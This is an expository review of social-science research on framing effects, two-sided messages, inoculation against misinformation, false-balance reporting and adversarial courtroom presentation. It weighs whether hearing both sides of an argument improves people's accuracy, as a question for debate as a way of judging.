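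They first had a separate set of people rate how persuasive various frames were, and used the ratings to pick strong and weak frames for each side. In the growth experiment, the strong frame in favour was about preserving open space, and the strong frame against was about economic costs. A weak frame against the policy held that ordinary voters lack the competence to decide such things. The 17 conditions included people who saw no frame, people who saw one side only, and people who saw various mixtures of strong and weak frames from both sides. These are the results that matter most here, with support expressed as a number between 0 and 1:

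| Issue | Frames seen | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Growth policy | None | .57 |
| Growth policy | Strong pro | .70 |
| Growth policy | Strong con | .40 |
| Growth policy | Strong pro and weak con | .80 |
| Rally | None | .41 |
| Rally | Weak pro | .50 |
| Rally | Weak pro and strong con | .26 |

The two strong frames on growth move support about equally far in opposite directions, to .70 and .40. The midpoint, .55, is almost exactly the level of support among people who saw no frame, so two frames like these should cancel out if people give them equal weight. Chong and Druckman found that evenly matched frames tended to offset each other, as Sniderman and Theriault had reported.

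The uneven pair had a very different result. The open-space frame alone raised support by 13 points, and adding an argument against the policy raised it by another 10, to .80. This fails the moderation test because support was higher than with the strong pro frame alone.

In the rally results, the weak frame worked only when it was unopposed. On its own, it increased support by 9 points. Among people who also saw a strong con frame, support was 24 points lower than with the weak frame alone and 15 points lower than with no frame. These figures do not show that the weak frame backfired, which would require support to be lower with both frames than with the strong con frame alone.

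Chong and Druckman explain this with three conditions for a frame to affect an opinion. The consideration it raises must be available, meaning that the person already understands it. Someone who doesn't know how growth limits affect house prices can't be moved by a passing reference to them. The consideration must also be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind when the person forms an opinion, and a frame can make it so just by mentioning it. Finally, the person may ask whether the consideration is applicable, that is, whether it is a good reason in this case.

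People often skip the last step. If a single frame brings something to mind and nothing prompts them to question it, they may go along with it even though it's weak. People can't follow two conflicting frames, so they have more reason to compare them, and a weak frame then becomes less persuasive. This explains why the weak rally frame had a different effect alone than with an opposing frame. Explaining a backfire also requires assuming that a poor argument makes people think worse of the whole side. They might reason that if this is the best case against a policy, the policy must be fine. Another, simpler possibility in the growth experiment is that voters don't like being told that voters are incompetent.

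The backfire is the most striking of these results but also among the less secure. If Chong and Druckman spread participants evenly over 17 conditions, each group had between 50 and 75 people. If support were a simple yes or no, a difference between 70% and 80% in groups of that size could easily be due to chance. Graded answers carry more information, but the exact size of the backfire is still uncertain. The broader finding is that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, so one strong frame could match a weak one repeated several times. That finding is more secure because it draws on many conditions.

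People were randomly assigned to frames, so their values were the same on average in every condition. Differences in values therefore can't explain why support for the growth policy was .57 among people who saw no frame and .80 among those who saw both sides' frames. This limits what Sniderman and Theriault can claim about values.

A higher correlation between values and opinions wouldn't show that the frames had cancelled each other out either. In the invented example, an uneven pair of frames might lead 95% of liberty-minded people and 45% of order-minded people to allow the rally. The 50-point gap would be wider than under either frame alone, so opinions would be more consistent with values. But overall support would be 70%, the same as when people heard only the free-speech frame, so the opposing frame wouldn't have offset its effect.

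### Persuasive frames and true ones

In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a "strong" frame is one that people rated as persuasive when they saw it. These frames also persuaded people in competition, which is informative because frames that work alone might have failed against an opponent. But neither experiment had a correct answer to check against, so the results don't show whether competition favors the frame better supported by the facts.

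Chong and Druckman themselves warn that a strong frame need not be a sound argument and may rest on exaggeration or prejudice. *Cognitive Biases and the Strength of Political Arguments* (Arceneaux, 2012) provides some evidence about what makes frames strong. Arguments that made people afraid of losing something were more persuasive, even when people also read a counterargument. Fear of loss is sometimes a good guide, but an advocate can provoke it even when wrong about how likely the loss is.

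Suppose people see both frames and 70% of them side with the stronger one, whether or not it is right. If being right has no effect on which side has the stronger frame, people will be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. If the correct side has the stronger frame in four disputes out of five, they will be right 62% of the time. If it has the stronger frame in only two out of five, they will be right 46% of the time. Chong and Druckman's experiments are consistent with all three scenarios, because they measured how far the stronger frame moves people, not how often that frame is right.

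Defenders of competition can reasonably reply that it did weed out poorly sourced frames, and that a source's reputation is useful information. Druckman had already shown in *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001) that people are choosy about sources even without an opposing frame. He attributed the same article about a Ku Klux Klan rally to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and only the version credited to the *Times* affected people's opinions. If reliable sources are right more often than unreliable ones, people who discount unreliable ones will tend to discount false claims, and the stronger frame will be on the correct side more than half the time.

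That is probably true on average in ordinary life. But it makes finding the truth depend on sources having the reputations they deserve. In Druckman's experiment, the text was identical under both names, so participants were responding to the name rather than the quality of the argument. An interest group that can get a respected professor to make its case would pass the same filter. And in many political disputes both sides have respectable sources, so the filter removes fringe claims but does little to help people choose between the claims that remain.

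A different defence is that frames carry information. Leeper and Slothuus argue in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. On that view, a second frame could improve people's judgments by telling them something they didn't know, even if they are poor at comparing arguments. This is a good reason to expect emphasis frames to provide some benefit that equivalence frames can't. But a frame can present true information selectively, and an advocate with a weaker case may have more vivid facts.

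### How much difference competition makes

The result of a single experiment depends on the frames the researchers chose. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 political framing experiments. Overall, framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, which had competing frames.

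Psychologists conventionally call an effect of about half a standard deviation medium and one of about a fifth small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a medium effect puts the average person who saw one frame above about 69% of those who saw the other. With a small effect this falls to 58%, and with no effect it would be 50%. So framing effects are substantially smaller when frames compete, but they don't disappear. Amsalem and Zoizner take their results to mean that political elites have only a limited ability to sway people by framing, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars have thought.

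The first conclusion is better supported than the second. A smaller average effect means that the choice of frame matters less, which is good if the frames are arbitrary. But the meta-analysis combines changes in opinion, not changes in accuracy. A strong frame paired with a weak one changes opinion a lot, while two equally strong frames leave it unchanged. If the meta-analysis includes enough studies of both kinds, and the stronger frame is sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, the average effect can be small even though hearing both sides gave no protection against the stronger frame. Studies with competing frames may also differ from the others in other ways, such as how familiar the issue is, which could explain some of the reduction.

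Equivalence framing effects are typically smaller than the 50-point reversal Tversky and Kahneman found with the disease problem. Kühberger's meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risky choice, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998), found a small to moderate overall effect, with large differences between research designs. A remedy that greatly reduces framing in the disease problem may therefore have a smaller effect to correct elsewhere.

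On issues that people already argue about, party loyalty can override frames entirely. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration policy. Voters responded to frames and party cues by relying more on their existing partisan attachments, regardless of the direction of the frames and cues. They resisted the frames without weighing them, which an analyst who looked only at average support might mistake for independent thinking.

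Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found something similar in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, which varied how divided the parties appeared to be. When the parties seemed far apart, people relied more on their party's endorsement and less on the substance of the arguments, and they became more confident in the resulting opinions. This complicates the idea that people "choose by their own values" after hearing both sides. Their opinions would closely match their political outlook whether the two frames had reminded them of their principles or had only helped them recognise which side was theirs.

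### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies varies which side is right independently of which side has the stronger frame. An experiment that did so could distinguish between three explanations that now look alike: opposing frames cancel out, the stronger frame wins, or people recognise the better-supported case.

The experiment would need factual disputes with a documented answer that few participants know, such as whether a city's rents rose faster after it passed a particular law. The researchers would write a truthful frame for each side of each dispute, and a separate group who don't know the answer would rate how persuasive each frame is on its own. The researchers would then choose disputes so that the stronger frame supports the correct answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. Disputes of the second kind aren't hard to find. For example, an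 account of a dramatic crime could be the stronger frame in a dispute about whether crime rose in a year when it fell. Each participant would see no frame, one frame or both, with the order of the two frames varied at random.

Suppose that people who see no frame are right 55% of the time. The three possibilities would give results something like these invented ones:

| Effect of seeing both frames | Correct when the stronger frame is right | Correct when the stronger frame is wrong | Average |
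|---|---|---|---|
| The frames cancel | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The stronger frame wins | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| People recognise the better-supported side | 70% | 65% | 68% |

The first two rows have the same average, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them. The middle columns can.

Another group should read the facts from both frames as a plain list, with no advocacy. If this group does as well as the people who saw both frames, the benefit comes from the information, and people could get it without competing frames. If this group does better, the framing causes harm that the opposing frame doesn't undo.

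The experiment would have to be larger than most of those described here. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two groups, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group if each person judges one dispute. Asking each person about several disputes would reduce that number. The number of disputes matters just as much, because with only five or six, one badly chosen pair of frames could decide the result.

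## Two-sided messages, inoculation and balanced coverage

Dual frames let each side make its own case. People often hear an opposing argument less directly, from a campaigner who raises an objection to answer it, or from a journalist who picks one spokesperson for each side. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on these arrangements, mostly to learn what persuades people or what protects them from persuasion. Only some of these experiments can show whether people also become better informed.

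### When the advocate chooses the objections

Suppose a mayor wants voters to approve a new bridge. In a one-sided message, she lists the benefits. In a non-refutational two-sided message, she also admits that construction will be noisy. In a refutational one, she adds that the crews will work only during the day.

In *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, Allen (1991) pooled experiments and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they refuted the opposing arguments, but less persuasive if they mentioned those arguments without refuting them. Allen took this as support for the discounting hypothesis, which holds that listeners give less weight to a speaker who ignores obvious objections. The results did not support a rival prediction that the best type of message depends on whether the audience already agrees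 with the speaker.

O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis covered 107 studies with about 20,000 participants and found the same pattern. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the main figures as correlations. The last two columns below express them as percentages, assuming half the audience is persuaded.

| Type of two-sided message | Studies | Average correlation | Persuaded by the two-sided message | Persuaded by the one-sided message |
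|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 42 | .08 | 54% | 46% |
| Non-refutational | 65 | −.05 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The usual explanation is that a speaker who brings up an objection seems better informed and more honest than one who hides it, which makes the rest of the message more believable. But the objection also gives listeners a reason to disagree. The mayor gains credibility and removes most of this harm if she mentions the noise and answers the objection, but if she only mentions it, she has given voters something to worry about.

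Advertising is a partial exception. Non-refutational messages did worse mainly on other subjects, such as politics and public policy. In advertisements, admitting a drawback made the advertiser more credible and did not make the advertisement less persuasive overall. Perhaps people expect advertisers to hide faults, so a small admission surprises them and adds enough credibility to offset the fault.

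These differences are small, and an advocate can't count on them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed meta-analyses of 30 choices persuaders might make, including whether to mention the other side. Across all 107 studies comparing two-sided with one-sided messages, the average correlation was −.002. This is about what one would expect from the table, because the gains from refutational messages and the losses from non-refutational ones nearly cancel out.

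The studies also differ widely around that average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. For two-sided messages it ran from −.28 to .27. In the audience from the table, the two-sided message could do anywhere from 28 percentage points worse to 27 points better than the one-sided message. Grouping studies by a single feature of the message or audience rarely made the direction of the effect predictable. Across all the choices O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, 90 of the 93 such subgroups had intervals that included both positive and negative effects.

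Some of this may come from small experiments. O'Keefe and Hoeken say researchers need about 780 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .10, but the median study in their review had 161. So a single experiment in which a two-sided message did very well or very badly is weak evidence of what the next experiment will find.

These studies measured whether people moved toward the advocate's position, not whether their views became more accurate, and the meta-analyses did not separate the studies by whether that position was right. If answering objections helps advocates equally whether they are right or wrong, the gain in persuasion is only a frame shift.

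The advocate also decides which objections people hear. The mayor might answer the complaint about noise but not mention a report that the bridge will cost twice as much as planned. Voters would feel that they had heard both sides, and would probably trust her more for it, but they would not have heard the argument most likely to change their minds, which an opponent would have raised.

O'Keefe's 2002 paper allows a more hopeful reading, because advocates who argued responsibly did not lose persuasiveness on the measures he reviewed. Messages that named their sources were slightly more persuasive (a correlation of .07 in 13 studies), as were messages that spelled out their supporting arguments (.14 in 18 studies). Arguing this way should be easier for an advocate with a good case, who has real sources to name and real answers to give. But O'Keefe notes that the studies mostly used sources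 that people would respect, and that the few studies of poor sources gave inconsistent results.

He also reviews evidence that strong arguments have a larger advantage over weak ones when people think harder about a message. If an opponent makes people think harder, hearing both sides could therefore improve accuracy when the strong arguments support the right answer. They may not, because researchers in this field have often chosen "strong" arguments by testing which ones people find convincing, much as Chong and Druckman chose strong frames.

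The two-sided message studies mainly show that advocates have a reason to answer objections rather than ignore them. They can't show what an independent opponent adds to a debate, because no one who raised an objection in these studies wanted it to succeed.

### Inoculating people against the other side

Answering an objection early may also make it less persuasive when an opponent raises it later. The psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a dose of weakened virus prepares the body for the full-strength virus.

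McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion* (1961). They used what McGuire called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people had almost never heard anyone question them. Two examples were that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis. McGuire expected such beliefs to be fragile because people had no practice defending them.

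College students first received a defence of some of the truisms. A supportive defence gave reasons to believe the truism, while a refutational defence mentioned arguments against it and then refuted them. In a later session the students read essays attacking the truisms and rated how strongly they still believed the truisms. For comparison, the researchers also measured belief in truisms they had attacked without a defence and in truisms they had neither defended nor attacked.

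The attacks greatly weakened belief in undefended truisms. Supportive defences, which gave only reasons to believe the truism, offered little protection. Refutational defences preserved much more of the belief. In a companion experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found that a refutational defence also helped against arguments it had not mentioned, so the students were not just repeating answers they had read. Banas and Rains (2010) later pooled 54 tests in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* and also found that inoculation protected attitudes better than supportive messages did, and that it worked about as well against new arguments as against those it had refuted.

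That second finding matters for accuracy because people who become resistant to arguments nobody has answered may resist sound ones. A defence that only gave people good answers to particular bad arguments would do little harm. For example, the defence of the truism about yearly chest X-rays protected advice that doctors no longer give to healthy people.

Inoculation theory does not require the protected belief to be true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, describe inoculation as exposing people to weakened arguments against an attitude they already hold. A cult leader who tells new members what their families will say, and why the families are wrong, uses the same method as a doctor who warns patients about a false rumour.

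Most recent work on inoculation applies it to misinformation, where the researchers decide in advance which claims are false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, divides an inoculation into a warning that someone may try to mislead you and a refutation of what they will say. Issue-based inoculations refute a particular claim, while technique-based ones teach people to recognise tricks used on any subject, such as emotional manipulation or faulty logic. Some inoculations supply the counterarguments, and others ask people to come up with their own.

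Such inoculations make people more resistant, at least for a while. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, found that they reduced the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. The first figure means the average inoculated person found the content less credible than about 64% of uninoculated people did. But both figures cover only misleading content, so they could be the same if people had become more suspicious of everything they read.

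A 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues also covered how people judged real information, but its methods are in dispute. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) reported "serious concerns" about it in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. *Correction* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed the stated criteria, which had mentioned only randomised trials, to add quasi-experimental studies. Lu, Hu and colleagues said that removing the quasi-experimental study in question gave comparable results.

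Either side in a debate can use inoculation. An advocate who speaks first can tell the judge what the opponent will argue and why it is wrong. If the opponent's argument is sound, the warning makes a correct verdict less likely. In a debate the opponent can at least point out any distortion of the argument, whereas the essays in McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment did not respond to the defences the students had read. Their results therefore show that a one-sided warning can work, but not how much of its effect remains after the opponent replies.

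### Better judgment or more distrust

A person can catch more false claims either by getting better at telling true claims from false ones or by becoming more willing to call any claim false. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two changes separately.

The theory assumes that each headline seems false to the reader to some degree. False headlines seem more false on average, but the two groups overlap because some true stories sound absurd and some false ones sound ordinary. The reader calls a headline false if it seems false enough to pass a cut-off. Discrimination is how far apart true and false headlines are in how false they seem. Response bias is the reader's general tendency to say "true" or "false", which depends on the cut-off.

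Suppose people judge 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, before and after some kind of training:

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| After training that only increases distrust | 80 | 40 | 70% |
| After training that improves discrimination | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A researcher who counted only the false headlines people caught would see the same improvement, from 60 to 80, in both kinds of training. The difference is in the true headlines, because in the second row, people also wrongly reject 20 more of them.

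The standard measure of discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the average true headline and the average false one on the reader's scale, in standard deviations. The calculation converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. For the first row, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84, so *d′* is 1.09. For the second row, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25, so *d′* is again 1.09. In the third row, *d′* rises to 1.68.

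Overall accuracy isn't a safe substitute for *d′*. If people became suspicious enough to call 95 of the false headlines false, with the same discrimination they would also reject about 71 of the true ones and be right only 62% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how common false headlines are. If nine headlines in ten are true, people in the first row are right 78% of the time and people in the second row 62%. Distrust that looked harmless in a balanced test would lead someone reading mostly accurate news to make many more mistakes.

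Readers already seem too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Training that only adds distrust would worsen their more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

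Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued that some well-known inoculations do this. They reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, two online games that teach players how people produce misinformation. Participants in these studies rated true and false news before and after playing, and most of the studies had a comparison group who played Tetris or did nothing. The original researchers had compared average ratings, which mix discrimination with response bias.

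The reanalysis used a method that avoids some of the assumptions behind *d′*. Participants had rated items on a scale, so the researchers could treat each point on the scale as the cut-off and count the true and false items on either side. Plotting these pairs of counts gives a curve whose shape shows how well people tell true items from false ones, whatever cut-off they prefer. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve this ability, and players called more items false whether they were true or not.

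Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think that such distrust could do more harm than the misinformation. In their example, someone who rejects good evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse a vaccine, while someone who believes that 5G phone masts cause the disease is at worst likely to vandalise a mast.

Supporters of inoculation have since replied with a much larger analysis than the critique, which covered five studies. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and people did not become more suspicious overall. The analysis addresses the right question because it separates better discrimination from general suspicion.

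The new analysis may not settle the matter, though. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford says it moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works, but he points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. For instance, the false items might have had clearer signs of being false than real misinformation does. Stafford also notes that Hoes and colleagues (2024), who collected their own data, found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

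The choice of headlines could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose training teaches people to reject any headline written in emotional language. In a test where 80% of the false headlines and 20% of the true ones are emotional, someone who follows this rule gets 80% right. If 60% of the true headlines are emotional too, as they might be during a war or an epidemic, the same person gets only 60% right, less than the untrained people in the table. The rule is informative only if writers of true stories seldom use emotional language.

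The ability to recognise a technique in a test may also not carry over to ordinary reading. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined inoculations against emotional manipulation in a more realistic setting, where people have to notice the technique unprompted. As the title indicates, the benefits were limited.

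These experiments are more relevant to debate than the studies of two-sided messages, because their tasks have right answers. If Simchon and colleagues are correct, people can learn to notice bad arguments, and it might be worth training judges before a debate. But the researchers who did the teaching knew which headlines were false, whereas a debater who warns the judge about the opponent's tricks may be defending the wrong answer.

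General distrust would also have a different effect in a debate. A reader can reject every headline, but a judge has to choose one of two answers, and might still choose correctly while trusting both debaters equally little. Distrust is more dangerous when it falls on only one debater. An accusation of manipulation is just another frame shift if it loses the accused debater as many votes when it is false as when it is true.

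### Balanced coverage of unequal evidence

A journalist who quotes both sides, unlike a campaigner, need not favour either. But if nearly all the experts agree, quoting one from each side can make the question look more open than it is. Media critics call this false balance and often cite climate change coverage as an example.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance when they know exactly how many experts are on each side. One experiment used the views of a panel of economists from leading American universities. Each participant saw one of four statements and a table with the percentage of the panel who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed.

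| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

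Some participants saw only the table. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax, the supporter wrote that the tax gives people an incentive to find the cheapest ways to reduce emissions, and the opponent wrote that a sufficient tax was not feasible worldwide. The labels made it clear that Koehler had picked one comment from each side.

All participants then rated how much the economists agreed with one another. They also estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement. Since the table contained everything needed to answer, the comments should have made no difference.

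Among the 393 people whose answers Koehler analysed, those who had read the comments saw a smaller gap in agreement between the statements on which economists strongly agreed and those on which they did not. The comments had nearly all of their effect on the first two statements, making the economists seem more divided than they were. They changed little on the last two, presumably because one economist on each side fairly represents a divided panel. People who had read the comments were also less likely to say that there was enough agreement on the first two issues to guide government policy.

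The effect was statistically significant for the general rating and for the question about two random economists, but not for the prediction about 20 more. The question about two economists is useful because the right answer can be calculated from the table. Two randomly chosen panel members would give the same response about 87% of the time on the carbon tax and about 34% of the time on the minimum wage. The comments moved people's estimates for the two kinds of issue closer together, although the real difference is large.

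Koehler found much the same with film reviews. In three similar experiments, participants estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films from counts of their positive, mixed and negative reviews. Five of the films had mostly excellent reviews and five had divided the critics. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. The excerpts made them distinguish less sharply between the two groups of films, though the differences were small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the well-reviewed films was 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them.

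People who saw only the counts might have exaggerated the distinction, so drawing less of one is not always a mistake. Koehler therefore also compared the estimates with the films' real scores. People who had read the opposing excerpts were significantly less accurate in the first experiment, but in the other two the differences could easily have been due to chance. The film experiments are fairly clear evidence that balanced quotes lead people to draw less of a distinction, but weaker evidence that they make people's estimates less accurate.

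The third film experiment suggests that attention matters. Participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, so they could not skip any, and the blurring was larger than in the other two experiments. Those who had read opposing excerpts perceived much less agreement among the critics than those who had seen only the counts, a difference of about one standard deviation. The effect could be larger still in news reports, where quotes are usually more prominent than statistics.

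Koehler's experiments can't show how much the counts helped, because he gave them to every participant. Earlier studies that he reviews did compare opposing views presented with and without information about where most experts stood, using articles on subjects such as the discredited link between vaccines and autism. This information reduced the distortion but did not always remove it. In one of these studies, numbers worked better alongside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. In *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), an article for a general audience, Koehler calls this kind of reporting "an imperfect remedy".

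Koehler considers several explanations. People may find it hard to discount a plausible argument even when they know that few experts accept it. Seeing one comment on each side may make the two sides seem equal. Or the disagreement may make people uncertain, and they then attribute some of that uncertainty to the experts as a group. It seems less likely that any additional comments would dilute the effect of the statistics. When he showed people two typical reviews that didn't conflict, the blurring was weaker, although the difference between typical and opposing reviews was not significant.

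All of these explanations could apply to debate, which gives each answer one advocate however strong the evidence is. If the rules assign someone to defend the wrong answer, the judge learns nothing from the fact that the debaters disagree and should ignore it. Koehler's participants had just as good a reason to ignore the disagreement, since he had told them how he chose the comments, but it still affected them. A judge who responded the same way would be less confident than the evidence justified, which could only lower accuracy when the evidence is overwhelming.

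But the economists in Koehler's experiment could not answer each other. In a debate, the advocate for the carbon tax could point out that the opponent speaks for 2% of the panel, and could explain why the statement can be true without a worldwide tax. Koehler's comments were closer to dual frames than to a debate. He also asked mainly about the experts' opinions, while a judge has to decide who is right. A judge could underestimate how many economists support a carbon tax and still conclude, after hearing both arguments, that its supporters have the better case.

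## Adversary presentation in court experiments and the effect of speaking order

Under the adversary system used in English and American trials, each side has an advocate, however weak its case, and the judge or jury mostly listens. Under the inquisitorial, or non-adversary, system of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. Defenders of the adversary system claim that it keeps judges from making up their minds too early and that rival lawyers uncover more of the facts. In the early 1970s, a psychologist, a law professor and a graduate student at the University of North Carolina tested both claims in the laboratory.

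### Judges who expect guilt

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) asked college students to decide whether a man assaulted in a tavern brawl had responded with more force than the law of self-defence allows. All the students heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 written to suggest that the force was lawful and 25 to suggest that it was not.

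According to *Procedural Justice* (1977), Diamond and Zeisel's review of a book on this research, the researchers led half the students to expect guilt by telling them before the trial about a series of cases in which the same kind of act had usually been unlawful. The other half had no such preparation.

In the adversary version of the trial, a student at a table marked "prosecution" announced the damaging facts and another at a table marked "defense" announced the favourable ones. In the non-adversary version, one person announced all 50 facts, still sorted into two blocks. The two versions differed only in who delivered the facts.

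Students with no induced expectation reached similar verdicts under both procedures. Those who expected guilt convicted significantly more often when one person presented all the facts. The difference was largest partway through the presentation, among students who had so far heard only the damaging facts.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of someone who seems to speak for both sides. That would fit the result at the halfway point. Students who have just heard the prosecution know that the defence has yet to speak, so they have more reason to reserve judgment than students listening to a single neutral presenter.

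The experiment is a reasonable test of invariance, because the verdict in one brawl shouldn't depend on how other brawls turned out. But it doesn't show which verdicts were accurate. The legal scholar Damaska pointed out in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that the researchers never defined a correct verdict, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right and those who resisted it wrong. The expectation could even be useful information. If most acts of this kind are unlawful, a statistician would start from that fact, though a court is supposed to ignore it.

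Damaska also doubted that the experiment compared the two legal systems. A continental judge questions witnesses, but the students in both versions only listened, and the researchers gave them statements to accept as facts rather than evidence they could question. He thought the procedure was closer to a pair of closing speeches. For the same reason, it is a fairly good model of dual frames. The result supports the limited conclusion that, in an evenly balanced case, hearing the two sides from two people weakens the influence of a prior expectation.

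The researchers later repeated some of their work in France, Germany and England. Students in all three countries, like those in the United States, preferred the adversary procedure. These preferences suggest what people find fair, but people can be satisfied with a procedure that gives them the wrong answer. Diamond and Zeisel also thought the experiments exaggerated the contrast with continental procedure, because prosecution and defence lawyers oppose each other in continental courts too.

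In *One-sided Evidence*, Brenner et al. gave 137 students six scenarios based on real cases and asked them to predict how a jury would vote. Their predictions could then be checked against the jury's vote. Students who had read only one side's arguments leaned toward that side, even though they knew they were missing the other side's. They predicted less accurately than students who had read both sides, but with more confidence. A jury's vote doesn't prove which side was right, but the result shows that knowing the other side's arguments are missing isn't enough to make people correct for them.

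### How advocates make a lopsided case look more even

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) examined how lawyers gather facts as well as how they present them. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students played lawyers in a similar case. They could buy facts from the experimenter on five occasions, and each fact cost more than the last, as in real investigations. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

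Half the students were partisans, who believed their pay depended partly on winning. The researchers told the rest to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and did not tie their pay to the verdict. The researchers also arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts each student found to favour the client.

Partisans did not search harder in general. They bought more facts than neutral lawyers only when most of what they found was bad for the client. Pairs of partisans put 18 or 19 different facts before the judge on average and pairs of neutral lawyers about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim that rivalry brings out more of the facts therefore got little support. However, rivalry did change the mixture that the judge received:

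| Share of discovered facts that favour one side | Share presented by two neutral lawyers | Share presented by two partisans | Share presented when only that side has a partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 60% |
| 25% | about 25% | about 36% | about 33% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 64% | 88% |

When only one side had a partisan, the mix of facts reaching the judge always shifted in that side's favour, but when both sides had one, it shifted toward the side with the weaker case. If the facts ran 3 to 1 against a client, the mix the judge received was closer to 1.8 to 1.

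The number of facts each side bought is enough to explain this. In the lopsided cases with two partisans, the lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which a quarter, about 7, were useful. The lawyer with the stronger case bought only 17, of which three-quarters, about 13, were useful. If each presents only the useful facts, the weaker side has 7 of the 20, or 35%. If both lawyers had bought the same number, its share would have stayed at 25%. Lind and colleagues attribute the distortion mainly to extra investigation by the weaker side. Partisans who faced each other in evenly balanced cases bought 19.6 facts on average. The lawyer with the weaker case bought about 8 more than that, while the lawyer with the stronger case bought only about 3 fewer.

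Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and extra digging by the side that seems to be losing can correct for that. If 40% of all the facts in a case favour the defendant but only 25% of the first batch do, then 36% is closer to the truth. But if 25% is accurate, 36% is further away, as Lind and colleagues acknowledged. The lawyers dig either way, and the judge can't tell from the result whether the digging made the evidence more representative or less. This resembles the false balance in Koehler's experiments, except that here the weaker side gains prominence by working harder.

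The 36% figure is based on only eight pairs of students, whom the researchers matched afterwards, and no judge gave a verdict on what the pairs presented. Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student had a single case, whereas a busy defence lawyer has many and may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and moving on to a client with better prospects. The distortion would then run the other way, making a lopsided case look even more lopsided.

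Facing an opponent may make advocates slightly more candid. Partisan students passed on almost no facts that hurt their clients, but slightly more when they believed the other lawyer was also a partisan. Diamond and Zeisel thought these students might be getting bad news out before the opponent could, as defence lawyers do when they ask a client about his criminal record. Lind and colleagues suspected that the students were so keen to win that they mistook damaging facts for helpful ones. Consistent with this, students who overestimated how many facts favoured them also tended to disclose more damaging ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, likewise suggests that playing an adversarial role skews how people in the legal system interpret the evidence in their own cases.

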